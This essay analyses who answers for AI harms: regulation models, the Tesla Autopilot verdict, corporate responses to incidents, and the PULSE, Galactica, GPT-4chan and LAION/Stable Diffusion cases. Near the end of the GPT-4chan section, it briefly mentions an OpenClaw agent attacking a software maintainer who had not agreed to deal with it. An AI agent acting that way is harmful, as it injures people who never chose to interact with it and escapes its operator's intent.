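A rule that puts the whole burden on the company nearest the customer can also weaken the model maker's incentive to make the model safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model of two companies. The upstream company builds a general-purpose AI system and chooses how safe to make it. The downstream company adapts the system and can make it safer. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. In the simplest version, each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more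 than the last.

If the companies split the revenue equally, each finds it worthwhile to add 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the downstream company alone to reach at least 0.49. The upstream company can stop spending on safety, because it knows that the downstream company must meet the standard. The downstream company does all the safety work, barely makes a profit, and stops at 0.49, so the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

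| Rule | Safety added upstream | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream minimum of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimums of 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If a binding rule sets suitable safety minimums for both companies, each can rely on the other to meet them, safety doubles, and both earn more. A promise alone would not achieve this, because the downstream company moves last and would profit by adding less safety than it had agreed to.

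The fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is small, and it happens only when the standard is slightly too weak. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in their simplest model, a minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot have this effect, but some weaker minimum always does as long as both companies receive part of the revenue. They found the same pattern in simulations of a second version, in which companies also invest in performance. But the model assumes that customers pay more for safer products and that the regulator can measure safety perfectly. A pharmacy's customers can neither measure safety well nor easily pay more for it. The result is therefore a reason to put duties on both companies, but not a good estimate of how large the effect would be in a real market. Although the result concerns safety standards, liability that fell only on the pharmacy chain could similarly tempt the laboratory to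 cut its own testing.

### How a jury divided the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

Juries divide responsibility without any of these formulas. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it, killing Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Angulo.

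Tesla had long argued in such cases that the driver was at fault. Autopilot had been involved in more than a dozen deaths in the United States, but Tesla had not yet faced a significant finding of liability in a litigated case, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In August 2025 the jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owed about $42.6 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) called the result a warning that blaming the driver "may not hold water with juries".

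The plaintiffs said the car lacked three features: a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They argued that any one of these would have prevented the crash. McGee could also have prevented it by looking up. If Tesla's design counts as one act, both parties have a Chockler-Halpern degree of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2. If each missing feature counts as a separate act, Tesla's combined Shapley share rises to 3/4. Neither calculation produces the jury's 67–33 split, so the jurors must have weighed something else, perhaps how careless they thought each party was.

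It is hard to know what the jury blamed Tesla for, because the plaintiffs went to trial only on strict-liability claims. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy group that campaigns for free enterprise, stresses that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. It argues that punitive damages are wrong when the manufacturer met industry standards and tried to reduce the risk, and the driver bore most of the blame.

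Business groups also dispute the liability finding. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for imaginary dangers and be hit from behind. It also argues that companies may add no safety features if adding one but not three more puts them at risk of a huge verdict.

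The objection about false braking is serious, since a safety feature can itself cause accidents. It has less force against the other two features. A company that sells a system that steers for the driver can expect some drivers to stop paying attention, and it can choose where the system works. The argument from industry custom is also limited, because custom alone cannot show that leaving out an inexpensive precaution was reasonable, even if every maker leaves it out.

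Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. So far, the case shows how one jury divided responsibility between a user and a manufacturer, but it sets no formula for anyone else.

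### Whom people blame, and who responds

In simple experiments, people's judgements come fairly close to Chockler and Halpern's measure. The review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes work by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, who asked participants how responsible individual members were for a group's result in a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted their answers better than a simple test of whether the result would have changed without that person, and better than a model based on the size of each person's error. But the players in such a game have similar tasks and, unlike the parties in an AI supply chain, no history of profits, warnings or broken promises.

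People agree less about who is to blame when workplace AI causes harm. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, reports that studies found a wide range of answers, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. Such disagreement is to be expected where companies have not settled who has which duty, and it means that a company cannot rely on common sense to assign blame after an accident.

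Being blamed for harm is different from responding to it. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied what happened after harms recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures. They downloaded 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025 and sorted the incidents by developer, deployer and the kind of people harmed. They then read 638 reports on the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had recorded a response.

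The editors meant to record official statements from the organisations allegedly responsible, but only five of the 163 reports they had marked as responses were such statements. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Another came from the operator of a security robot that had collided with a small child. Even these official statements gave little detail about what the organisations had learned or would do differently.

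Most of the other reports recorded reactions from victims, parents and lawmakers, or companies' answers to journalists or regulators. In those answers, companies often blamed someone else in the chain. After *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said that an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When a system for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer said that customers could adjust it to their own practice. Both statements may have been true, but they don't settle what each company should have checked.

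Richards and colleagues conclude that an identifiable culprit does not make accountability more likely. The same organisation was both developer and deployer in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a recorded response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them involving deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response. But many of the recorded responses came from the public rather than a company, which weakens the comparison. Anonymous deepfakes of schoolgirls may provoke more public anger. The finding that only five of 163 reports were official responses is much stronger evidence that companies rarely volunteer an account.

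A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft responded to the harm from Tay with a blog post, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when its technology harmed another organisation. Richards and colleagues found no response from a large technology company in the group of incidents where another business had deployed its language model. These groups of cases are small, come almost entirely from English-language news and were submitted mostly by a few people, so they cannot show how often companies respond in general. But they suggest that a model's developer can more easily stay silent when it sells through another business.

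### When the nearest person takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company that made it. A pharmacist would have been in this position if the pharmacy chain had asked them to approve hundreds of chatbot replies an hour. The chain could say that a professional had checked every answer, although nobody could have checked them properly at that speed.

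McGee is a harder case. He controlled the accelerator and could have kept his eyes on the road, so the jury had good reason to give him most of the responsibility. But a system that steers well most of the time also makes it easier for a driver to look away, and public opinion can reflect this. Richards and colleagues note that when Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, some journalists asked why Tesla was allowed to sell the system and did not simply blame the driver.

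Chatbot companies move responsibility towards users less dramatically, through warnings. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, point to the advice under ChatGPT's answers to check important information. The companion service Character.AI reminds users that they are not talking to a real person, and its competitor Replika warns that its AI is not equipped to give advice. Maitra and colleagues accept that such warnings can be sensible, but object that a company may use them in place of a safer design, while the product's confident tone encourages people to trust it.

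Companies can reasonably reply that users control some of the risks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that the company wants to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". A lawyer who files a document full of invented cases could have looked them up and has a professional duty to do so. The lawyer also knows legal research and is better placed to check that document than the chatbot's maker. Maitra and colleagues agree that courts have rightly penalised lawyers for this. No design can prevent every deliberate misuse, and a company that tried would make its product much less useful to everyone else.

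So a warning can fairly move responsibility to a user who understands the risk and has a practical way to avoid it, as the lawyer does. The pharmacy's customer did not know that the model had lost its warnings about medicines. She also had no practical way to check its answer, because she would have had to ask the pharmacist, whose workload the chatbot was meant to reduce.

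## Do researchers answer for the models they publish? PULSE, Galactica and GPT-4chan

Researchers can pass some responsibility to users by calling a model "only research", much as companies do with warnings. The argument is that a paper or demonstration is unfinished work meant for experts, so anyone who relies on it or builds a product from it takes over the duty of care. The three researchers in the pharmacy case could say this about their method for direct answers. Three disputes between 2020 and 2022 tested the argument on real models.

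### PULSE and the white Obama

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) presented a way to turn a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. The program searches the faces that StyleGAN, an image generator from NVIDIA, can produce until it finds one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk. It can't recover the lost detail, because many different sharp pictures shrink to the same blurred one, so the sharp face is not a real person's.

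Students at Duke University had published the PULSE algorithm. According to Andrey Kurenkov's account of the dispute in The Gradient, a Twitter user called Bomze made it easy to use on 19 June 2020 by posting Face Depixelizer, an online tool built on it. The next day another user posted a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama that the tool had turned into the face of a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) reported that the program also gave distinctly white faces to the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

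Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the data. StyleGAN had learned from mostly white faces, and he said the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. He added that engineers needed to worry about this more than researchers did, because the consequences of bias were "considerably more dire in a deployed product than in an academic paper".

He argues that engineers who build products have a stronger reason than researchers to prevent harm from bias, because a biased product can affect everyone it is used on, while a biased picture in a paper affects few people. In his view, the fault is in the data, so engineers can also prevent the harm by retraining the system on better data.

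Even some of LeCun's critics accepted that products do more damage than papers. The weak step in his argument is the assumption that the next person will retrain the system. Menon and colleagues used StyleGAN as other researchers had trained it, and presented the lack of retraining as an advantage of their method. The Verge points out that many companies also build products directly on research data and algorithms without adjusting them for racial disparities.

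Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that biased data did not account for all the harms of machine learning. She also pointed to a tutorial in which she and a colleague had discussed how the research community itself treats data, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias*. In the tutorial, she told computer vision researchers that fairness was also about society and that scientists could not "shy away from that fact", Khari Johnson reported in VentureBeat.

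David Ha, a research scientist at Google, explained part of the case more fully than Gebru had in her short, angry tweets. Researchers choose the best methods by comparing them on shared test sets, called benchmarks. If a benchmark is biased, he argued, the field will favour methods that share the bias, and telling engineers to retrain them later does not help. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, told The Verge that research sets norms for engineers. LeCun answered that he had never denied this. He also said he had not meant that data were the only source of bias, and that other sources included the model's design and the way people deploy it.

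By then the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. They still disagreed about whether an engineer's greater responsibility reduces the researcher's. It doesn't have to, since in the earlier release example the company's full degree of responsibility did not cancel the data author's.

### What the Duke team changed

During the dispute, Menon and colleagues added a section on bias and a model card to their paper. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. Gebru had helped introduce model cards in 2019.

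The additions support her point about research practice. The team had tested PULSE on CelebA HQ, the accepted benchmark for sharpening faces, and it had found a matching face every time. They now reported that almost 90% of the faces in CelebA HQ are white and warned that this might hide bias in their field. Researchers could do everything their field expected and still miss a fault that a stranger found in a day.

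The team then ran PULSE on a more balanced dataset, using 100 photographs for each group and five attempts per photograph. It found a matching face in 79.2% of attempts for Black people, 83.4% for white people and 90.2% for Latino or Hispanic people. These figures do not measure whether PULSE changed a person's race, because a white face that shrinks to the same pixels as Obama's photograph counts as a success. The team acknowledged that the test showed only whether PULSE had found a face, not how varied the faces were.

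The Duke team's results mostly support LeCun's view of the cause. The team considered several explanations and settled on StyleGAN, citing another group's finding that 72.6% of the people in its pictures were white. But the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces for Obama from the same StyleGAN by searching it differently, so the search method may have played a part. The Duke team had tried many random starting points and said this made no difference.

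PULSE needs about five seconds per picture, so the missing check, with 500 attempts for one group, would have taken a single graphics processor about 40 minutes. Looking at the results for a few dozen photographs of people of colour would have been quicker and more revealing. Raji called the failure to test for this negligent, and it is hard to disagree given how little time the check needed, though such negligence was common and nobody reported an injury from it.

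A circuit designer who commented on Synced's article made the best case for the researchers. Circuit researchers publish incomplete designs that fail in important cases, and leave industry to fix them before use. Progress would be slow if every paper had to present a finished design. Another commentator pointed out that researchers need the old, biased datasets to compare their methods with earlier ones, and thought it enough to state the bias openly. I think that standard is about right for a paper, but the Duke team could not disclose a bias they had not looked for.

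The new model card describes the face version of PULSE as "purely" an art project and unsuitable for identifying anyone. The warning against identification is accurate and useful. The art label is less convincing, because the introduction to the same paper mentions consumer photography and photo restoration as uses for this kind of software. The label also came after Bomze's tool was online. The team had chosen StyleGAN's faces because they looked so good. Fabian Offert, whose criticism Kurenkov quotes, argued that the team could have avoided the trouble by demonstrating the method on something other than faces.

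### Galactica's three days

The Duke team published a method, and somebody else put it in front of the public. Two years later Meta, formerly Facebook, both published a paper on a language model, *Galactica*, and released the model openly. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained it on more than 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts. They presented it as a possible new interface for science that could write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. They also wrote that a model which stores facts in its weights may blend them together and produce false statements, an error known as hallucination.

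Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica on 15 November 2022 and took it down two days later. Users quickly found errors. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, said that 85% of a Galactica article about him was wrong. The model gave the blog AI Weirdness a list of approved medical uses for Bigfoot's toenail clippings. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found that it cited papers that did not exist. He expected such text to slip into real scientific work, where it would be hard to detect, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022).

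Subtle errors are more dangerous than the last example, which is funny and would fool nobody. In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, researchers asked about their own fields and got the right terms with the wrong details, such as a mix-up between two related algorithms. They argued that a summary is no use as an explanation if the reader has to be an expert to check it. The pharmacy's customer was in the same position as a reader without that expertise.

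LeCun defended Galactica as a demonstration, not a finished product, and compared it to a car's driving assistant. That comparison is weaker now that a jury has assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a crash involving one. When Meta took the demonstration down, he tweeted that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". Meta left the model itself available to researchers, according to Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*.

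A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, made the "only research" argument more directly. In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), she called Galactica "absolutely a research project" and described its release as low-key. She said people had suddenly expected a product they could use to write their papers, and that this was never the intent.

Taylor and colleagues said that Galactica had helped them write the abstract and conclusion of their own paper, and LeCun predicted that scientists would use it to write real articles. Meta had encouraged everyone to try the demonstration, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work he hypes* (2022). AI Weirdness criticized Meta less for Galactica's failure to work than for promoting it as though it did.

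Ross Taylor, Galactica's first author, was more candid than his employer. In a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced, he wrote that an overstretched team of eight had released a base model "without checks", relying on four disclaimers about hallucination. The team had also wanted to learn what scientists would ask such a model, so that they could train it better. This was a real research purpose, but it made the public part of the experiment. Taylor complained that journalists had asked questions outside the model's field, though he conceded that the team should have known better.

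His account also shifts some of the blame to the team's superiors. Eight overworked people could not do the work of a product launch on top of their own research, so the duty fails Porter and colleagues' test of fair assignment. Earlier that year, Meta had dissolved its Responsible Innovation team, whose job was to look for harm from the company's products. The Conversation's article said this team might have prevented the mistake.

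Galactica's defenders can fairly point out that two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also hallucinated, and that about 100 million people were using it every month within two months. Pineau maintained that Galactica hallucinated less than other models of its time. Nobody has shown that the three-day demonstration corrupted any published science. The Decoder doubted that stopping Galactica would solve anything, since scientists would turn to general models that might be less accurate. These are good reasons to think that the critics exaggerated when they called Galactica a turning point for misinformation, but another company's carelessness doesn't excuse Meta for skipping the checks.

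*Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, a letter in the newsletter The Batch, supported the research and the researchers, but its writer would have preferred a demo only after a more thorough assessment of the risks. Pineau came close to agreeing when she said that Meta would now manage such a release. Meta made researchers fill in a form to get access to its next model, Llama, but someone leaked the weights within about a week.

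### GPT-4chan and the people who did not know

Five months before Galactica, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available language model, on posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racism and hatred are routine. The training data came from a public academic dataset of more than 134 million posts, according to *Automated Trolling*, a teaching case from the University of Pittsburgh.

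Kilcher then let bots running the model post on /pol/ without telling anyone there. The bots wrote more than 30,000 messages in a few days. Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic as you'd expect* reported that he got around the forum's defences by routing the posts through the Seychelles, and that many users took about two days to notice something was wrong. On 3 June 2022 he published a video about what he had done. He also published the model's weights and the code for running them on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, but he did not release the code for the bots.

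He had just used the model in the real world without strict limits, but in the model card he advised people not to do this because the model was very likely to produce hate speech.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused Kilcher of experimenting on people without their knowledge or consent. Mellor (2022), in *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'*, quotes her objection that many of the forum's users were under age and that some belonged to the groups the bots insulted. Kilcher told journalists that the bots were a prank and that people on /pol/ expected both bots and vile language. He said the users had suffered only some puzzlement about a person from the Seychelles.

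He repeatedly asked his critics for a concrete instance of harm. On the model's discussion page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, he added that it had to be harm that people could not do just as well with GPT-J, the older GPT-2 or a list of swear words.

Kilcher's challenge deserves an answer, because his critics could not name a victim. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, could say only that the bots had reinforced the forum's opinions and that it was "not impossible" that they had pushed somebody over the edge. That is too weak to support a claim for damages. But Kilcher first made the challenge within days of the release, and this kind of harm would be spread thinly over many readers and hard to trace. One critic compared him to a polluter who asks to see the particular case of lung cancer he caused.

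The second half of the demand is the excuse that Thompson rejects, that somebody else could have done it anyway. It has some force as an argument about risk, because publishing a model changes little if the model adds nothing to what is already available. Kurenkov replied in The Gradient (2022) that Kilcher had saved other people from having to find the data, train the model or work out how to run it. Kilcher accepted that the effect was above zero but doubted that it was significant.

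None of this justifies Yannic Kilcher's use of the GPT-4chan bots. Oakden-Rayner objected that he had used people without asking them. That was true whether or not anyone was hurt, just as a doctor wrongs patients by secretly giving them a harmless pill.

Kilcher defended publishing the weights by saying that researchers could use them to study and detect hate speech. Kurenkov agreed that this was possible and listed several earlier projects that had trained models to generate hate speech for that purpose, but none of those projects had released such a model. Kilcher also claimed that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3 because it scored slightly better on a benchmark of common misconceptions. Kurenkov showed that all these models scored worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. GPT-4chan's higher score probably meant that it had moved a little closer to random guessing.

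### Removal and censure

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before he published the model, but the site did not yet have a way to limit access to approved users. After the complaints, it switched off the feature that let visitors try the model in their browser, then blocked downloads, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan*. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had put copies elsewhere. Clément Delangue, the site's chief executive, said he would probably have tried to discourage the experiment on 4chan if Kilcher had asked. One of his colleagues admitted they should perhaps have asked Kilcher to wait.

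Oakden-Rayner thought the host should review models for harm and require people to apply for access to dangerous ones, as some medical databases do. Kilcher had collected logs of the bots' conversations and offered them to researchers who wrote to him, so he could have handled access to the weights the same way.

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University published a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. Liang and Reich accepted that someone might have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, but they called using GPT-4chan to post hateful messages deceptively a "clear example of irresponsible practice". Kurenkov signed, as did Pineau, who explained Galactica's release a year later.

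Dustin Tran, a senior research scientist at Google Brain, also opposed the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan. But he wrote that a letter against "a single independent researcher" looked like a mob with pitchforks, and that there must be more civil and practical ways to respond. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes his objection, which concerns the penalty and doesn't make Kilcher less at fault. Liang and Reich wrote that the AI community had no agreed norms for releasing such models, and it is harsh to make an example of one man for breaking rules that nobody has written. That defence applies much better to releasing the weights than to running the bots, because researchers have long had rules about consent.

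### The label and the act

LeCun and Pineau called models research to lower expectations of them. Kilcher lowered expectations by saying that his bots were not research. Calling them research would have raised the question of which ethics board had approved them. The same label can therefore reduce a person's duties in one case and increase them in another, so it cannot determine responsibility.

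It still matters that research usually reaches fewer people, who know more about its limits, and that other researchers can learn from it. Publishing PULSE's code allowed a stranger to expose its bias in a day, and keeping the code secret would have hidden the bias too. But these facts count only if they are true of the particular release. Galactica's public demonstration also reached non-experts, regardless of how Meta described it.

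People who publish a method or a set of weights let others decide how to use it. Their main duties are to test for obvious faults, report what they find and correct mistakes. They also have to consider the worst likely use before publishing, because they can never recall what they publish. The Duke team didn't test well enough, but it handled the correction well. Kilcher plainly disclosed the danger of his model, but he gave the weights to anyone when he could have asked for a name and a reason.

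Running a demonstration, even a free one, is closer to selling a product than publishing weights is. Meta chose the audience and wrote the promotional claims, and no engineer at another company could catch the model's mistakes before readers saw them. But Meta could end the demonstration within hours, and nobody can recall weights once they are published. A short, well-supervised demonstration may therefore be safer than a quiet release of the same model for download.

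Unlike users of PULSE and Galactica, the people who met Kilcher's bots had not chosen to use a model. A disclaimer could not have helped, since the experiment depended on their not knowing they were talking to bots. Kilcher is almost entirely responsible for that. The creators of the dataset and of GPT-J helped to cause it, but they took no part in the decision to post.

The same approach works for more recent models. *GPT4chan Series Release* announced two new models trained on 4chan posts, the larger of them based on a 2025 model from the French company Mistral. The developer's reasons include that such a model is fun to talk to. This is not research in any strict sense, but it is a milder act than Kilcher's because the developer published weights and left /pol/ out of the training data. The developer has the same duty as a university to test the models and describe what they produce.

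The institute that makes OLMo 3, the open model mentioned earlier, owes the same tests as Meta even though it is a nonprofit, because people can build the same products on its model's weights. It should get credit for publishing enough about the model's training for outsiders to find the Llama-written prompts in it. A company that opens a new chatbot to the public and calls it a research preview is doing what Meta did with Galactica, and should have someone check the chatbot before release.

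AI agents make it easier to cause the third kind of case by accident. The software maintainer whom the OpenClaw agent attacked had not agreed to deal with it, just as the users of /pol/ had not agreed to deal with Kilcher's bots. The agent's operator may not have intended the attack, and may have thought of the whole thing as an experiment, but still decided to let the agent interact with strangers.

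## How academic data and open models enter commercial products

Unlike PULSE, Galactica and GPT-4chan, Stable Diffusion became a successful commercial product. The model, which generates images from written descriptions, went from a university paper to a commercial service in eight months. A non-profit collected the data, academics designed the model and a start-up paid for the computing. When people asked who was responsible for what the model produced, each group could say that another was responsible.

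Much of the detail comes from *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the English High Court's judgment in the photograph agency's case against the start-up. The judge quoted messages that outsiders would not normally see.

### LAION's five billion links

LAION is a non-profit registered in Hamburg whose volunteers build large public datasets. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* that companies such as OpenAI and Google had trained their best image models on private collections of hundreds of millions or billions of pictures. Researchers elsewhere could not build comparable models or check the data for faults, and the volunteers wanted to make both possible.

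The researchers who built the LAION-5B dataset began with Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and picked out images with alt text, the short description that screen-reading software reads aloud to blind users. Their programs downloaded each image and used CLIP, a model from OpenAI, to score how well the picture matched the description. Pairs with English descriptions had to score at least 0.28, and other pairs at least 0.26. This test removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion.

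LAION publishes the web addresses and descriptions of pictures but not the pictures themselves. Anyone who wants to train a model on the dataset has to download the pictures, which takes about a week on ten machines. If a website deletes a photograph, later users of the dataset cannot get it, but earlier users keep their copies.

The volunteers tried to filter out illegal images automatically. They left in pornographic, violent and racist material and tagged what their software could recognise, partly so that researchers could study how to clean such datasets. They wrote that "the user can decide whether to include content". The software tagged roughly 175 million images, about 3% of the total, as sexual. In a test, an early version of the software missed about 3.5% of such images. At that rate, software that correctly tagged 175 million sexual images would miss about six million more.

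Schuhmann and colleagues strongly advised against using the dataset in products. In their datasheet, a standard set of answers about a dataset's origins and proper use, they wrote that putting a model into production with the data as they stood was "neither safe nor responsible". They also ruled out military and surveillance uses. Yet they chose the CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone use the material commercially if they credit the source, so a company could ignore the advice and still comply with the licence.

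A company could find some encouragement in the paper's appendix, where the team wrote that the tags gave confidence that a model trained on the data would not produce unexpectedly unsafe images. But in the main text, they warned readers not to rely on the same tags to make the data safe enough for a product. The team also expressed mixed views about a project on analysing faces. The datasheet treats it as a sign that people could misuse the dataset to identify others, while the main text lists it as evidence of the dataset's usefulness.

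The University of Washington advised that LAION's work needed no ethics review, because the data were public and the volunteers did not interact with the people in the pictures. The usual rules on consent clearly applied to Kilcher's bots because the bots did interact with people. LAION's volunteers probably collected pictures of far more people than the bots interacted with, and they acknowledged that someone in a photograph might not have agreed to its being posted online.

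### From a university model to a commercial service

In December 2021 Robin Rombach and other members of CompVis, a university research group led by Björn Ommer, worked with Patrick Esser of the software company Runway to publish a new method for generating pictures with diffusion models. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Their method does this on a compressed version of the picture, which needs much less computing. They also published the code and weights of a model they had trained on an earlier LAION dataset. Stability AI, a British start-up, had no responsibility for that model.

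Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, then agreed to let Rombach and a colleague use the company's computing cluster at Amazon. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the cluster had 4,000 processors and the training took about a month. By August 2022, more than 10,000 people were testing the model and making 1.7 million images a day. Early testers' ratings of pictures had also helped select the "beautiful" subset of LAION-5B used in the training. A company's testers had thus helped shape a non-profit's data, the kind of loop that Cen and colleagues describe.

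On 22 August CompVis released the finished weights on its GitHub and Hugging Face pages. It called them "research artifacts" and permitted commercial use, but advised against such use without further safety measures. At the same time, Stability announced the release, linked to those pages and recommended DreamStudio, its commercial service running the same model. By October, Mostaque said, DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, who had made over 170 million images. Rombach joined Stability as head of research that autumn.

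Ommer and Mostaque both claimed credit for Stable Diffusion. LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) quotes Ommer calling it "our AI model" and describes Stability as a supporter that had provided the servers. Stability's Mostaque had called it "our cutting edge open image model" in June, when he was looking for funding, but in September he told The Verge that a research institute was releasing it.

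Each organisation left responsibility for preventing harm to whoever used its work next. LAION told people who trained models to examine the data first, and CompVis told companies to add safeguards. Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that the licence treated ethical and legal use of the model as "your responsibility". The company included a classifier to block unwanted images, but users could easily adjust it. Each warning was sensible, but nobody had the job of checking the whole system before release. Widder and Nafus found that the engineers they interviewed also left responsibility to others.

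Two weeks before the release, the Hugging Face engineer Apolinário Passos worried in a group chat that someone might make "horrible things" with the open model and tell everyone they came from Stable Diffusion. If the model were purely academic, he thought, its makers could answer "yeah, but here's the model card with the biases acknowledgement". He suggested giving the open model a different name from Stability's service, but both kept the name Stable Diffusion. Passos may only have wanted to stop people confusing an unfiltered model with a filtered one, which is a fair aim, but his message shows that people close to the release expected abuse and had begun to think about how to answer for it.

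Two months later Runway published version 1.5 of the model, and Stability asked Hugging Face to take it down. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member julien-c reported that Stability considered the release a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that Esser and Rombach had developed Stable Diffusion, and thanked Stability for its "compute donation". Stability withdrew the request. In the Getty case, Stability argued that it had not published versions 1.1 to 1.4 on the CompVis pages. Together, its claim to own version 1.5 and its denial that it published the earlier versions come close to what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability, though they do not strictly contradict each other because they concern different versions.

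Stability also told users less about the training data as the model became more commercial. It disclosed in the model cards for versions 1 and 2 that LAION-5B contained adult material, and explained its filtering in the version 2 card. The judge noted that the cards for the XL versions of 2023 no longer described how Stability had trained the models or mentioned adult, violent or sexual content in the data.

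### The charge of data laundering

The technology writer Andy Baio called this arrangement "data laundering" in 2022. Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2022) quotes his claim that companies "avoid accountability and potential legal liability" by leaving data collection and training to non-commercial groups. It was unclear whether training a model on copyrighted pictures was illegal, and Baio thought a legal case would be harder to make against a non-profit or a university than against a company.

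Stability and Hugging Face sponsored LAION-5B, and Stability donated computing to LAION around the time the dataset came out. Two LAION-5B authors also worked with Stability. Richard Vencu had been an employee since February 2022, the month before the dataset appeared, and in August 2022 Stability described Katherine Crowson as its lead developer of generative AI.

But laundering suggests hiding where something came from, and these groups published that information. Schuhmann and colleagues named their sponsors, and the early model cards named the dataset. LAION had released a collection of 400 million pairs in 2021, and CompVis had trained its first model on it without Stability's involvement, so the researchers plainly had their own reasons for the work. Stability maintained in court that its investment was speculative and that nothing suggested it had received anything but goodwill in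 return. The claim about goodwill is harder to accept, since Stability offered the model through DreamStudio from the day of its public release and soon announced $101 million in funding.

LAION's main defence is that openness lets outsiders look for faults. Abeba Birhane and two colleagues examined its earlier dataset and described the misogyny and pornography in it. LAION responded by improving the tags in LAION-5B and adding a watermark detector. No outsider could have examined the private collection of 400 million pictures behind OpenAI's CLIP in this way. EU law partially exempts open-source models for similar reasons.

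Scrutiny protects people only if someone acts on it before the data reach a product. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, concludes that developers have largely ignored LAION's warning, citing the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney as examples. The project thinks perhaps hundreds of other commercial models have used LAION-5B, but this is a guess because few companies disclose their training data.

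LAION's other defence is that whoever uses the data chooses what to include. Companies can make that choice, as Stability did when it used LAION's tags to filter version 2, but the people in the pictures had no part in it. They could search for pictures of themselves with LAION's tool and ask LAION to remove a link, but by then a model might already have been trained on the photograph.

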